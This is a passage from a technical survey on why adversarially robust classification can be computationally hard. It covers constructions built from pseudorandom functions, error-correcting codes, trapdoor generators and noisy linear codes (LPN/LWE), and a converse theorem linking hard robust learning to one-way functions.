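whose coefficients are easy to compute. Taking the inner product with v shows that the unknown integers n_i = v·x_i satisfy the same relation. The coefficients are effectively random real numbers, so hardly any other small integers satisfy it, and LLL can find the right ones. Solving the equations v·x_i = n_i then gives v. The method depends on the exact values of individual inputs, which an average does not preserve.

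Diakonikolas and colleagues later proved that matching moments makes even these infinitely thin layers hard for statistical query algorithms. LLL therefore outperforms every efficient statistical query algorithm on them, so the known exceptions are no longer limited to finite fields.

Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm does not solve the 2018 task because the task's layers are blurred. For integer layers, the algorithm tolerates a thickness of about 2^(−d), ignoring constants in the exponent, and irregularly spaced layers must be thinner still. In 1,000 dimensions, 2^(−d) is about 10⁻³⁰¹, whereas the layers in the 2018 task have thickness 1/m, which is more than 10⁻³ because m is smaller than d. Zadik and colleagues also say that their algorithm fails under noise of inverse-polynomial size. Had Bubeck and colleagues hidden one direction and left out the blur, Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm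 would recover it from 2d examples. Bubeck and colleagues added the blur to keep the correlations in their proof finite, but the case that the task is hard for all efficient algorithms now depends on it.

### How much the other evidence adds

Several other families of algorithms fail on a single hidden direction with matching moments. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) shows this for a powerful hierarchy of convex relaxations, and *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) shows it for tests that compare a polynomial of the data with a threshold. These results make it less likely that a standard technique outside the statistical query model solves the task. They give little evidence about whether unusual algebraic techniques could solve it, since sum-of-squares algorithms and low-degree polynomial tests also fail on the thin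 layers that LLL handles.

Noise usually defeats the algebraic methods. Gaussian elimination no longer solves the parity problem if a small fraction of the labels are wrong. But Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, describes a recent counterexample to the idea that noise always restores hardness. Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that, for a class of noisy and highly symmetric detection problems, no efficient algorithm succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail. A construction based on an error-correcting code refuted the conjecture. Low-degree and statistical query lower bounds agree under fairly general conditions, so the refutation is a reason for caution about both kinds of lower bound. Wein still counts hidden-direction problems among the successes of the low-degree method, because its predictions there are consistent with the best known algorithms for noisy data.

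A reduction from a cryptographic problem would also rule out unusual techniques. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) credits Bruna and colleagues with the first such result for Gaussian data with hidden layers, which they based on worst-case lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gave a direct reduction from learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations modulo an integer when each equation is slightly wrong. If that problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish an ordinary Gaussian from one with evenly spaced, slightly blurred layers in a secret direction.

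This reduction does not cover the 2018 task, whose layers sit at the unevenly spaced roots of Hermite polynomials. Gupte and colleagues call proving that such distributions are hard for all algorithms a "tantalizing open problem". They also consider that mixtures of g layers in n dimensions might be easier than statistical query bounds suggest, perhaps taking time poly(n) · 2^(g²). Even that running time would not make the 2018 task easy, because the task has about m layers in each hidden direction and m is a power of d, so 2^(m²) grows faster than any polynomial in d.

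The reduction gives a closely related task that is hard for all efficient algorithms, if learning with errors is hard. In Gupte and colleagues' problem, each Gaussian input a comes with a number b, equal to s(a·w) plus a little noise, modulo 1, where w is a secret direction and s is a known scale. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell b from a random number. Inputs with b near 0 get label 0, and inputs with b near 1/2 get label 1. The two labels occupy alternating layers along w, and any efficient learner that separated them would also distinguish b from random. Adding the extra coordinate makes ordinary learning easy, as before.

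The robust radius of this task is smaller, because neighbouring layers with different labels are only about 1/(2s) apart. Even under the stronger assumption that learning with errors is hard for subexponential-time algorithms, the reduction needs s to be slightly larger than √(log d), so the radius slowly shrinks as the dimension d grows. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes this assumption as widely used and consistent with the state of the art.

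## Hard tasks built from pseudorandom functions and error-correcting codes

In the hidden-layer tasks, a robust classifier withstands only changes that are tiny compared with a typical input. Tasks on bit strings allow much larger changes, because an error-correcting code can protect a message even if a constant fraction of its encoded bits are changed.

### A generator with a trapdoor

Bubeck and colleagues made the first attempt in November 2018. They started from the task of distinguishing a pseudorandom generator's outputs from random strings, which no efficient program can do. To make an efficient classifier possible, they switched to a generator with a trapdoor, secret information that lets its holder recognise the outputs quickly. According to *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, Vazirani and Vazirani introduced such generators in 1983 and showed that the Blum-Blum-Shub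 generator is one.

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator uses a number N = pq, where p and q are large primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. It starts from a random square x₀ modulo N and squares repeatedly, so that x_i = x_{i−1}² mod N. It outputs the parities of x₁, x₂ and so on, followed by the last number in full.

With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and x₀ = 4, the next numbers are 16, 25 and 9. The output consists of the parities of 16 and 25, followed by 9 in binary, which gives 01 0001001.

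Anyone who knows the factors of N can check such a string by working backwards. The number 9 has four square roots modulo 77 (3, 25, 52 and 74), and only 25 is itself a square modulo 77. Its parity is 1, which matches the string. Repeating the step gives 16, whose parity of 0 also matches. The factors make these roots easy to find even when N is huge. A random string of realistic length almost never passes this check, because every parity has to match by chance.

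The output looks random to any efficient algorithm that lacks the factors of N, under the quadratic residuosity assumption that no such algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares. Training examples don't help, because anyone who knows N can produce outputs by squaring, without the factors. If an efficient learner succeeded at this task, we could train it on examples we made ourselves and use its classifier to tell outputs from random strings. By the counting argument for finite classes, a learner with unlimited time needs only about as many examples as N has digits.

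Finally, Bubeck and colleagues added a label bit to make ordinary learning easy.

### Why the trapdoor corrects only a few changes

Bubeck and colleagues originally stated that the factors also give an efficient classifier that tolerates changes in a constant fraction of the bits. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan noticed a gap in the argument. The factors make it easy to recognise an unaltered output, but not necessarily an altered one. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged the gap in the version published in 2019.

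In the small example, flipping the last bit turns 9 into 8, which is not a square modulo 77, so the check fails and the holder of the factors mistakes the string for a random one. The check works only if the last number is intact. Errors in the parities would do less harm, since the holder could recompute them all from the last number and allow some mismatches.

The holder can undo a few changes by trying every possible correction. A 1,000-bit string has about half a million possible corrections if up to two bits were changed, but far too many to try if up to ten were. The search takes polynomial time only if the number of changes stays constant as the strings grow.

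A cleverer method may exist, but Degwekar and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the factors still help to recognise the output even in a simpler case, where the attacker deletes the last number and leaves every parity intact. Davis, Green and colleagues examined a similar question in *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator*, which studies a related generator from an international standard. The standard recommends particular values of N, and correspondence from the standards process indicates that the US National Security Agency generated them, so it would know their factors. Davis and colleagues found that the factors give no obvious way to break the generator. They also proved that the generator would stay secure if its central function were an ideal random permutation that anyone can invert. A general attack would therefore have to exploit the algebra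 of the actual function, and they could neither find such an attack nor rule one out.

An error-correcting code avoids the problem. If the task encodes the generator's output before adding the label bit, the decoder restores the exact output and the holder of the factors can run the usual check. But once a code provides the robustness, the task no longer needs a trapdoor generator. It needs only a secret that lets its holder compute something a learner cannot predict, which a pseudorandom function provides.

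### The pseudorandom function task

Degwekar and colleagues fix a secret key k and draw a random string x of n − 1 bits for each input. The two classes are

label 0: (0, Encode(x, F_k(x)))

label 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x))).

The initial 0 or 1 is the label bit. F_k is a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output, and Encode turns the n-bit message into an m-bit codeword that can be decoded after any m/8 changes. The last bit of the message is a check bit that equals F_k(x) if the label is 0 and differs from it if the label is 1. Kearns and Valiant had used the same pairs, without the code or the label bit, as a task that is hard to learn even without an attacker.

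As a toy example, let x have three bits, let the key be 101, and let F_k(x) be the parity of the bits of x where the key has a 1, which are the first and third. The code repeats each message bit three times.

| x | F_k(x) | Input with label 0 | Input with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 0 111 111 000 111 | 1 111 111 000 000 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 111 000 111 000 | 1 111 000 111 111 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 000 111 111 111 | 1 000 111 111 000 |

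Suppose the attacker changes the first bit of the top right string to give 0 111 111 000 000. A classifier that reads the first bit now outputs 0, which is wrong. Someone with the key ignores that bit and decodes the rest to x = 110 with check bit 0. Since F_k(110) is 1, which differs from the check bit, the label must be 1. With the key 001, F_k(110) would be 0 and the same string would have label 0. Anyone who cannot predict F_k(110) therefore learns nothing about the label from the altered string.

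The toy version's keyed function is a parity, so each training example gives a linear equation for the key, and Gaussian elimination finds the key from three independent examples. Its repetition code is also weak. Flipping two bits in the last block turns 0 111 111 000 111 into 0 111 111 000 001, which decodes to the wrong check bit and therefore the wrong label. The real construction replaces the parity with a pseudorandom function and the repetition code with a much better code.

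### Why the task has the required properties

Ordinary learning is trivial because the first bit always equals the label. The rule that outputs this bit has zero error for every key, so a learner needs no data.

An efficient robust classifier also exists. It discards the first bit, decodes the other m bits to a string x and a check bit, and compares F_k(x) with the check bit. The decoder recovers x and the check bit even if an attacker changes up to m/8 bits, so the classifier has zero robust error. Both the decoder and F_k run in polynomial time.

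To prove that no efficient learner can find a useful robust classifier, consider an attacker who sets the first bit of every input to 0. Suppose that some efficient learner outputs classifiers that are right with probability 1/2 + γ on these altered inputs. We could then adapt Valiant's argument and test whether an unknown function f is pseudorandom or truly random:

1. Choose random strings x and random labels, query f at each x, and build training examples with f in place of F_k.
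2. Run the learner on these examples to get a classifier h.
3. Build one more input from a fresh x and a random label y, set its first bit to 0, and see whether h outputs y.

If f is a pseudorandom function F_k, h is right with probability 1/2 + γ. If f is truly random, the check bit for a fresh x is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of y, so h is right with probability exactly 1/2. No efficient test can distinguish the two kinds of function, so γ must be negligible.

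The argument works only if the fresh x is absent from the training data. With a million examples and a 128-bit x, the chance of a repeat is about 3 × 10⁻³³. The strings x can also come from a smaller set. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) proves that pseudorandom functions secure even against programs with hard-coded advice are hard to learn under the uniform distribution over any set with more than polynomially many members.

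The attack in this proof is very weak. It changes at most one bit, does the same thing to every input and doesn't depend on the classifier. Knowing the attack in advance doesn't help the learner. It could train on altered examples and correctly conclude that the first bit is useless, but it would still face the original problem of predicting F_k. Letting the learner choose the strings x for its training examples wouldn't help either, since the test can query f on any strings the learner chooses.

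Learning this task robustly takes little data. With a 128-bit key, about 9,300 examples are enough to reach 1 percent robust error with 99 percent probability. But the obvious way to find a key that fits them is to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys.

Better codes raise the tolerance further. Codes with efficient decoders can correct any fraction of changed bits below 1/4, though the codewords get longer as the fraction approaches that limit. Degwekar and colleagues also sketch a version that tolerates any fraction below 1/2, using a pseudorandom function with a longer output and a decoder that returns a short list of possible messages. No classifier can withstand changes to half the bits, because any two strings of even length have a midpoint that differs from each in at most half the positions. An attacker could turn an input of either label into that midpoint.

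### A robust classifier that no efficient program can evaluate

If we replace F_k with a fixed function g that is hard on average, the task moves from World 4 to World 2. Hard on average means that no efficient program computes g(x) correctly on random x with probability noticeably above 1/2. Inputs with label 0 are now (0, Encode(x, g(x))), and inputs with label 1 are (1, Encode(x, 1 − g(x))).

Ordinary classification is still trivial because a classifier can read the label bit. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the message, compute g(x) and read off the label, so it tolerates m/8 changes. Once the attacker overwrites the label bit, any efficient classifier that did better than guessing could be used to predict g(x). No amount of training helps, because the learner must output an efficient classifier.

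One can prove by a counting argument, without any unproven assumption, that some functions are hard on average. A random function g assigns a random bit to each of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. By a standard bound for coin flips, a fixed circuit agrees with g on more than a fraction 1/2 + 10⁻⁹ of these strings with probability at most e^(−2.5 × 10¹²). There are fewer than e^(5 × 10¹⁰) circuits with a billion gates, so the probability that any of them does this well is negligible.

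Cryptography would also require an efficient way to generate pairs (x, g(x)). The task with g assumes these pairs are available even if no efficient program can generate them, so it is a less convincing model of data from an efficient process.

Degwekar and colleagues remove this drawback but need a cryptographic assumption. They use a one-way permutation f, which is a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings, and a hard-core bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x but which no efficient algorithm can predict from f(x). The message is f(x) followed by b(x) or its opposite. A program that generates the data picks x first, so it can easily compute both parts, whereas a classifier is given only f(x) and would have to predict b(x).

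The construction also works for narrower notions of efficiency. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) introduced an early version and suggested choosing a g that is hard only for neural networks of a certain size, which would be more realistic than a function that takes exponential time. A robust classifier would then exist but be too complex for the networks in use, so no change to their training could make them robust.

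Nakkiran also gives an example with linear classifiers, on data much like Schmidt and colleagues' inputs of +1 and −1. Each coordinate agrees with the label with probability 0.51, so the sign of their sum is almost always right. The sum of n coordinates is typically about 0.02n in size, but an attacker who can shift every coordinate by 1/2 can change the sum by 0.5n. Every linear classifier has substantial robust error on this task. Rounding the coordinates before classifying again removes the attack, so a slightly richer class of classifiers is enough for robustness here, unlike in the task with g.

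### A simpler proof from any hard learning problem

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) replaces the pseudorandom function with any class of functions that is hard to PAC-learn. Each new input consists of 2t + 1 copies of each bit of an original input x, followed by one bit for its label c(x). A majority vote within each block of copies recovers x after any t bit changes.

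If an efficient algorithm could learn this new task robustly against t changes, where t is at least one, we could use it to learn the original class efficiently. We would convert each training example to the new format, which is easy because its label is known, and run the robust learner. To classify a new x, we would repeat its bits, put a random bit where the label bit belongs and apply the learned classifier. This input differs from the correct encoding of x in at most one bit, so a robust classifier still gives the right answer. Since the original class is hard to learn, no efficient robust learner can exist for the new task.

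This proof needs a weaker assumption than the pseudorandom function task does. The existence of one-way functions implies that some classes are hard to PAC-learn, but researchers believe the converse is false. The proof also works under both definitions of robust error. It extends to learners that can ask for the label of any string they choose, if the original class is hard for such learners too.

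In exchange, Gourdeau and colleagues prove a weaker result. Their theorem as stated rules out efficient learners that reach any desired robust error on every target, whereas Degwekar and colleagues show that efficient learners cannot even beat guessing on a random key. The repetition code also tolerates changes in only about a fraction 1/(2n) of the bits. For n = 1,000 and t = 100, the inputs have about 201,000 bits, so the attacker can change 0.05 percent of them. Gourdeau and colleagues note that a standard family called BCH codes needs only about n + t log n bits, or about 2,000 here, so the attacker could change 5 percent of them. Degwekar and colleagues' code keeps the fraction at 12.5 percent for messages of any length.

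### What remains without the label bit

The label bit looks artificial, since real data rarely has one coordinate that contains the label. If we delete it from the pseudorandom function task, robust learning remains exactly as hard and the efficient robust classifier still works. The task therefore stays in World 4, whose definition does not depend on ordinary learning. But ordinary learning becomes as hard as robust learning, so the task no longer resembles practice, where classifiers are accurate until someone attacks them. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the hardness comes from the pseudorandom function, not the alterations.

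The task therefore needs an easy but fragile clue to the label, though the clue can be longer than one bit. Suppose the input starts with 100 copies of the label. A majority vote over the copies is robust to 49 changes, so robust learning is easy up to that budget. With 50 changes, the attacker can turn the copies into 50 zeros followed by 50 ones whatever the label was, and the learner must again predict F_k. If the codeword is long enough, the classifier with the key still tolerates far more than 50 changes. With a longer clue, learning becomes hard at a larger budget.

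Nakkiran hides the clue in the differences between paired coordinates, each a number between 0 and 1. In half of the pairs, the two numbers are equal if the label is 0 and differ by 2ε if it is 1, where ε is the largest change the attacker may make to a coordinate. The other pairs encode the bits of x, with a difference of 0 or 1/2. Addition wraps around from 1 to 0, so each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed and reveals nothing about the label or x.

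With ε = 0.05, the label changes the differences in the first group of pairs from 0 to 0.1. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives an accurate classifier, even when random noise of size up to ε disturbs every coordinate. But an attacker can erase the clue by moving each number in a pair 0.05 towards the other. The attacker cannot erase the bits of x, because their differences of 0 and 0.5 can change by at most 0.1. A robust classifier must therefore recover x and compute the hard function. Nakkiran uses g as this function, and replacing g with F_k gives a task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn.

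The attack works only if distance wraps around like the addition. Nakkiran's theorem uses ordinary distance, which lets some pairs with label 1 reveal their label. For example, 0.98 and 0.08 differ by 0.1 with wraparound but by 0.9 without it, and no allowed change can make them look like a pair with label 0. With many pairs, at least one such pair almost always occurs. Treating each coordinate as a position on a circle repairs the construction.

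All of these clues are still deliberately added to a problem that was already hard. Degwekar and colleagues avoid such additions in another task, built from noisy linear codes. In that task, ordinary learning is easy on the clean data, and the attacker's noise makes learning hard.

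## Hard tasks built from noisy linear codes

In Degwekar and colleagues' second task, the clean inputs obey exact linear equations, which a learner can find by elimination. An attacker who flips a few random bits makes those equations useless to anyone without secret information.

### Noisy linear equations

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the problem of solving linear equations modulo 2 when some of the right-hand sides are wrong. Choose a random matrix A of bits with n rows and m columns, a random secret s of n bits, and an error string e of m bits, each of which is 1 with probability η. The solver receives A and

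b = sA + e (mod 2).

The search version of LPN is to find s, and the decision version is only to tell whether b came from this formula or is a uniformly random string. The two versions are equivalent. The strings sA form a linear code, in which the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword, so solving LPN amounts to decoding a random linear code.

As a small example, suppose the rows of A are 110110110 and 011011011. The secret s = (1, 0) gives the codeword 110110110. If the error flips the fifth bit, the solver receives 110100110. The second equation is then s₁ + s₂ = 1, but the fifth is s₁ + s₂ = 0. The true secret satisfies eight of the nine equations and no other candidate satisfies more than four, so the solver can find it by trying all four candidates. With n = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates.

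Gaussian elimination fails because it adds equations together. A sum of k equations is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2η)^k)/2, so at 10 percent noise a sum of 20 equations is wrong 49.4 percent of the time. A solver could instead pick n equations and solve only those, but for n = 1,000 the chance that all of them are correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. Refinements of this idea take time 2^O(ηn). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes two methods that are faster at constant noise, running in time 2^O(n/log n) and 2^O(n/log log n). Both need more than the 8n equations that each input supplies in the task below.

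Learning with errors (LWE), which a variant of the hidden-layer task relied on, is the same problem modulo an integer q, with a small error in every equation. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives an example with q = 17 that begins

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (mod 17).

The solution is s = (0, 13, 9, 11). It makes the left side 262, which is 7 modulo 17, so this equation is off by one. LPN is the case q = 2.

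### Codewords and flipped codewords

In the codeword task, A is a random matrix with m = 8n columns. An input with label 0 is a random codeword sA, and an input with label 1 is a random codeword with every bit flipped. The tiny code gives these inputs:

| Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|
| 000000000 | 111111111 |
| 110110110 | 001001001 |
| 011011011 | 100100100 |
| 101101101 | 010010010 |

Without an attacker, the learner flips the label-1 examples back and uses Gaussian elimination to find a basis for the code. For n = 1,000, about 1,010 examples are enough with probability above 99.9 percent. The learned classifier outputs 0 if a new string is a sum of basis strings, and 1 otherwise.

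Now suppose the attacker flips t randomly chosen bits, without looking at the input or the classifier. A codeword becomes sA + e, which is an LPN instance whose matrix the learner already knows. If LPN is hard at this noise level, no efficient algorithm can tell sA + e from a uniformly random string r. Flipping every bit of r gives another uniformly random string. Writing **1** for the all-ones string and ≈ for computational indistinguishability, we get

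sA + e ≈ r, and r has the same distribution as r + **1** ≈ sA + e + **1**.

The two labels therefore look alike, and no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing.

A classifier with unlimited time can compare the altered string with every codeword and every flipped codeword and choose the nearest, which works if no codeword is close to a flipped one. The difference between a codeword and a flipped codeword is itself one of the 2ⁿ flipped codewords. Apart from the all-ones string, each of these is uniformly random over the choice of A, so fewer than 20 percent of its bits are 1 with probability at most 2^(−2.2n). The probability that this happens for any of them is at most about 2^(−1.2n). With overwhelming probability, every codeword therefore differs from every flipped codeword in at least 20 percent of positions, so the classifier is correct after any changes to fewer than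 10 percent of the bits.

### A trapdoor made of short checks

In the tiny code, each block of three bits contains an even number of ones if the label is 0 and an odd number if it is 1. A classifier can find the label by checking each block and taking a majority vote, and one flipped bit changes only one of the three votes. A long random code has no such short checks, but one can build a code that has hidden short checks and still looks random.

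Degwekar and colleagues do this with a method from Alekhnovich's public-key encryption scheme:

1. Choose a random matrix A with n rows and 8n columns, and a random n-by-n matrix S.
2. Choose a matrix E with n rows and 8n columns, where every row has exactly t ones in random positions. Here t is an odd number close to √n/3.
3. Stack A on top of SA + E to form a matrix H with 2n rows.

The codewords are now the strings y with Hy = 0. Each row of H is a parity check, since a codeword must have an even number of ones in the positions the row marks. Every row of SA + E is an LPN instance with noise rate t/8n, so if LPN is hard at that rate, H looks like a random matrix. But subtracting SA from the lower half leaves E, so the rows of E are also valid checks, and each covers only t positions.

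The holder of E classifies a string by counting how many of these short checks fail. If n is one million, inputs have eight million bits and t is 331. A codeword passes all one million checks, and a flipped codeword fails all of them because 331 is odd. Almost certainly no bit appears in more than 331 checks, so an attacker who flips 1,000 bits changes the outcome of at most 331,000 checks. Fewer than half of the checks then fail for label 0, and more than half for label 1. In general, this classifier withstands √n changes, or about 0.35√m.

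A learner can use elimination to find all the valid checks, but there are 2^(2n), and the short ones are hidden among them. To prove that no efficient learner beats guessing, Degwekar and colleagues give the learner H and let the attacker flip t random bits. They first replace H with a truly random matrix. This cannot noticeably change the learner's success rate, because otherwise the learner could be used to solve LPN. The code is now random, so they can use LPN again to replace the noisy codeword with a uniformly random string, which contains no information about the label.

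The guarantee holds only for large n. For n = 1,000, each hidden check covers nine positions. A learner could choose a random quarter of the positions and use elimination to list the 2,000 checks that contain exactly one of the chosen positions. Each nine-position check has about a 23 percent chance of being on the list, so the learner would find more than 200 of the 1,000 hidden checks in one round. For n = 1,000,000, the same search would need around 10³³ rounds to find a single hidden check.

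### Why the tolerance is of order √m

In this version, the nearest-codeword rule still withstands changes to a constant fraction of the bits, but that fraction falls to about 2 percent because the code now has at least 2^(6n) codewords, which lie closer together. For inputs of eight million bits, the rule withstands about 160,000 changes, compared with 1,000 for the efficient classifier.

The gap comes from the length of the checks. If the attacker flips ε random bits, a check on t positions contains about tε/m of them on average. When that number is well above one, the check is almost as likely to fail as to pass, whatever the label, so the efficient classifier needs tε to be at most of order m. To withstand changes to a constant fraction of the bits, it would need checks of constant length, which a learner could find by trying every small set of positions.

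When t and ε are both of order √m, known methods take about 2^O(√n) time to find the checks or to decode without them. Sparser checks, on about n^0.1 positions, would let the classifier withstand about n^0.9 changes, but hiding them would require LPN to be hard at a noise rate of about n^(−0.9), where known algorithms take only 2^O(n^0.1) steps. That is still more than polynomial time, so setting t and ε to order √m is a choice about how strong an assumption to make.

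### Constant noise and preprocessing

The hidden-check version relies on LPN at noise rates of order 1/√n. At a constant rate, such as 10 percent, nobody knows how to build a comparable trapdoor, and Degwekar and colleagues assume that none exists for random codes. Under their assumption, called LPN with preprocessing, an efficient algorithm cannot tell noisy codewords from random strings, even with polynomial-length advice from an algorithm that had unlimited time to study the code.

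Under this assumption, the task with a random code has no efficient robust classifier. If one existed, the preprocessing algorithm could find it and pass it on as advice. The classifier would distinguish noisy codewords from noisy flipped codewords, so it would also distinguish at least one of the two from random strings. This kind of task therefore belongs to World 4 at low noise with hidden checks, and to World 2 at constant noise.

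In the formal theorem, the attacker can flip almost a quarter of the bits. No classifier withstands every change of that size, because the nearest flipped codeword is only about 30 percent of positions away and the attacker can move the input halfway there. Setting the noise rate just below 10 percent fixes the theorem, and the assumption allows this because it covers every constant noise rate.

Advice plausibly does not help at constant noise. For n = 1,000, even the shortest checks of a random code cover about 140 positions. With 10 percent noise, the probabilities that such a check passes and fails differ by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Decoding with preprocessing is also NP-hard in the worst case, though the task requires it to be hard for random codes.

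Advice does help at much lower noise. In *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing*, Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study codes in which every nonzero codeword has close to half ones. Their advice is a list of short checks, and their algorithm counts how many fail, much like the trapdoor classifier. It decodes in polynomial time at noise rates of order (log n)²/n, compared with (log n)/n for the best method without advice. For n equal to one million and constants set to one, these rates are about 0.04 percent and 0.002 percent. Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that, for most codes, no rule that compares the number of failed checks with a threshold can do better with advice of polynomial length. Other kinds of rule might do better, so the preprocessing assumption remains a conjecture.

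### The same task modulo q

Degwekar and colleagues give a similar construction from LWE. Inputs with label 0 are strings sA modulo q, and inputs with label 1 have q/2 added to every coordinate. The adversary's budget now limits how much each coordinate can change. The trapdoor is a matrix T of zeros and ones with AT = 0 modulo q, so each column of T selects coordinates that sum to zero modulo q in inputs with label 0.

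If the attacker changes every coordinate by less than q/(4m), each of these sums moves by less than q/4. Adding q/2 to an odd number of coordinates moves a sum by q/2, so the holder of T can still recover the label. For n = 1,000, the construction uses a modulus of one billion and about 32,000 coordinates, and the classifier that uses T withstands changes of about 7,800 per coordinate. A computationally unbounded classifier withstands changes of a constant fraction of q, for example 100 million.

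Here A is almost exactly uniform even though it comes with a trapdoor, whereas the matrix H in the LPN version looks random only to efficient algorithms.

### Generating examples without classifying them robustly

Once a learner for the codeword task has a basis for the code, it can do more than classify clean inputs. It can add up random basis strings to produce fresh codewords with exactly the right distribution, and flip them to produce examples of label 1. It can also compute the exact probability of any clean string. Kearns and colleagues introduced these two abilities in 1994 as stronger forms of learning, and called them generator and evaluator.

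In the pseudorandom function task, a learner cannot produce an example for a new string x, because that would require predicting the function. The one-way permutation task allows anyone to generate examples but has no efficient robust classifier. In the codeword task with hidden checks, examples are easy to generate and an efficient robust classifier exists, but it is hard to find.

A lack of data therefore doesn't explain the failure. The learner can generate as many examples as it has time for, apply the attacker's random noise to them and train on the results, but it still does no better than guessing. Knowing the clean distribution is not enough either, because the probability of a noisy string under each label is a sum over all the codewords it could have come from, and their number grows exponentially with n.

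### Comparison with the pseudorandom function task

| Task | Assumption | Changes an efficient robust classifier withstands | Learner can generate examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom function | one-way functions exist | m/8 | no |
| Codewords with hidden checks | LPN is hard at noise rates of order 1/√n | about 0.35√m | yes |
| Codewords of a random code | LPN with preprocessing is hard at constant noise | no such classifier exists | yes |

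The codeword tasks need stronger assumptions, because they depend on particular problems being hard. There is good evidence that LWE is hard. Regev explains that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems, in some cases with the help of a quantum computer. Learning theorists still rely on LWE, and Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) uses a strong form of it to show that even small decision trees are hard to learn when there is no attacker. The quantum attack that Anthropic reported in November 2026 concerns lattices with extra algebraic structure, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes no improved attack on the unstructured lattices that plain LWE is based on.

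LPN at low noise had no comparable support until June 2026. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, then showed that an efficient LPN solver would give two efficient algorithms. For every code, either the first would decode it from random noise or the second would distinguish noisy codewords of its dual code (the set of all its parity checks) from random strings. The result covers the noise rate that the hidden checks need, but it supports the hardness of LPN only under the assumption that no such pair of algorithms exists. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is non-standard and that they know of no independent study of it.

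Degwekar and colleagues consider the codeword task more natural, though they admit that this is subjective. Coding theorists studied how to recognise noisy codewords long before anyone asked about robust classifiers. In the codeword task, unlike in the pseudorandom function task, the attacker's changes create the difficulty.

Another unnatural feature of the codeword task is that it needs perfectly clean data. Flipping a single bit of a codeword usually produces a string that is neither a codeword nor a flipped codeword, so the ordinary classifier cannot tell which class it came from. If the original inputs contained as much random noise as the attacker adds, ordinary learning would be as hard as robust learning.

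## What hard robust learning implies for cryptography

Most of the hardness results so far depend on a cryptographic assumption. Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse, that one-way functions exist if a robust classifier exists but efficient learners cannot find one.

### The converse theorem

The theorem needs three conditions:

- An efficient program can generate the task, by drawing a secret key and then producing examples with either label.
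- For each label, some classifier is right on every allowed alteration of at least 90 percent of inputs.
- A single efficient attacker P, fixed in advance, alters inputs so that every efficiently learned classifier is right at most 60 percent of the time.

Degwekar and colleagues summarise the theorem as applying to tasks with an efficient robust classifier, but the proof never runs that classifier, so the theorem covers World 2 as well as World 4.

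The proof applies P to random inputs with label 0 and to random inputs with label 1, which gives two distributions of altered inputs. The robust classifier outputs 1 on at least 90 percent of the second distribution and at most 10 percent of the first, so the two are far apart. But any efficient test for telling them apart is also an efficient classifier, and no efficient classifier is right more than 60 percent of the time. An efficient test can therefore output 1 at most 20 percentage points more often on the second distribution than on the first.

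Two distributions like these yield a one-way function, by a standard result. Let f be the function whose input is a key, the random bits that generate a training set, a label b, and the random bits that generate and alter one more example with label b. Its output is the training set and the altered example, without b. The function is easy to compute because it only runs the generator and the attacker.

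Suppose we could efficiently find a random preimage of any output of f, meaning an input chosen at random from all those that produce it. We could then classify an altered example by finding a preimage and using the preimage's label. A key of polynomial length allows only finitely many tasks, so by the counting argument a training set of polynomial size contains enough information to classify almost as well as the robust classifier. With distributions at distance 0.8, a single random preimage has the right label in about (1 + 0.8²)/2, or 82 percent, of cases. A majority vote over many preimages brings this close to 90 percent. Both figures exceed the 60 percent that efficient learners can reach, so no efficient algorithm can find random preimages of f. Another standard construction turns any function with this property into a one-way function.

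Any fixed gap between the best possible accuracy and what efficient learners achieve is enough, because the vote over preimages gets as close as we like to the best possible.

One-way functions yield the pseudorandom function task, so tasks that meet the three conditions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Therefore, if any such task exists, even one where the adversary can change only one bit, there is also one in which an efficient classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits.

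### Kinds of hardness the theorem misses

The theorem needs its first condition. A counting argument proves that there is a function g that is hard on average, and the task built from g meets the other two conditions. If those two were enough, the theorem would prove that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P ≠ NP. The task may fail the first condition, because there may be no efficient program that generates its examples.

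The third condition excludes attackers who study each classifier before attacking it, which is how most attacks on neural networks work. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against such attackers implies one-way functions. A game-theoretic argument gives a partial substitute. For every time limit T, it produces one attacker that fools all classifiers running in time T, but this attacker needs time polynomial in T. Computing f includes running the attacker, so if the attacker takes T² steps, a version of f that resists inverters with n³ steps takes about n⁶ steps to compute. This falls short of a one-way function, which must run in one fixed polynomial time and resist inverters with any polynomial running time.

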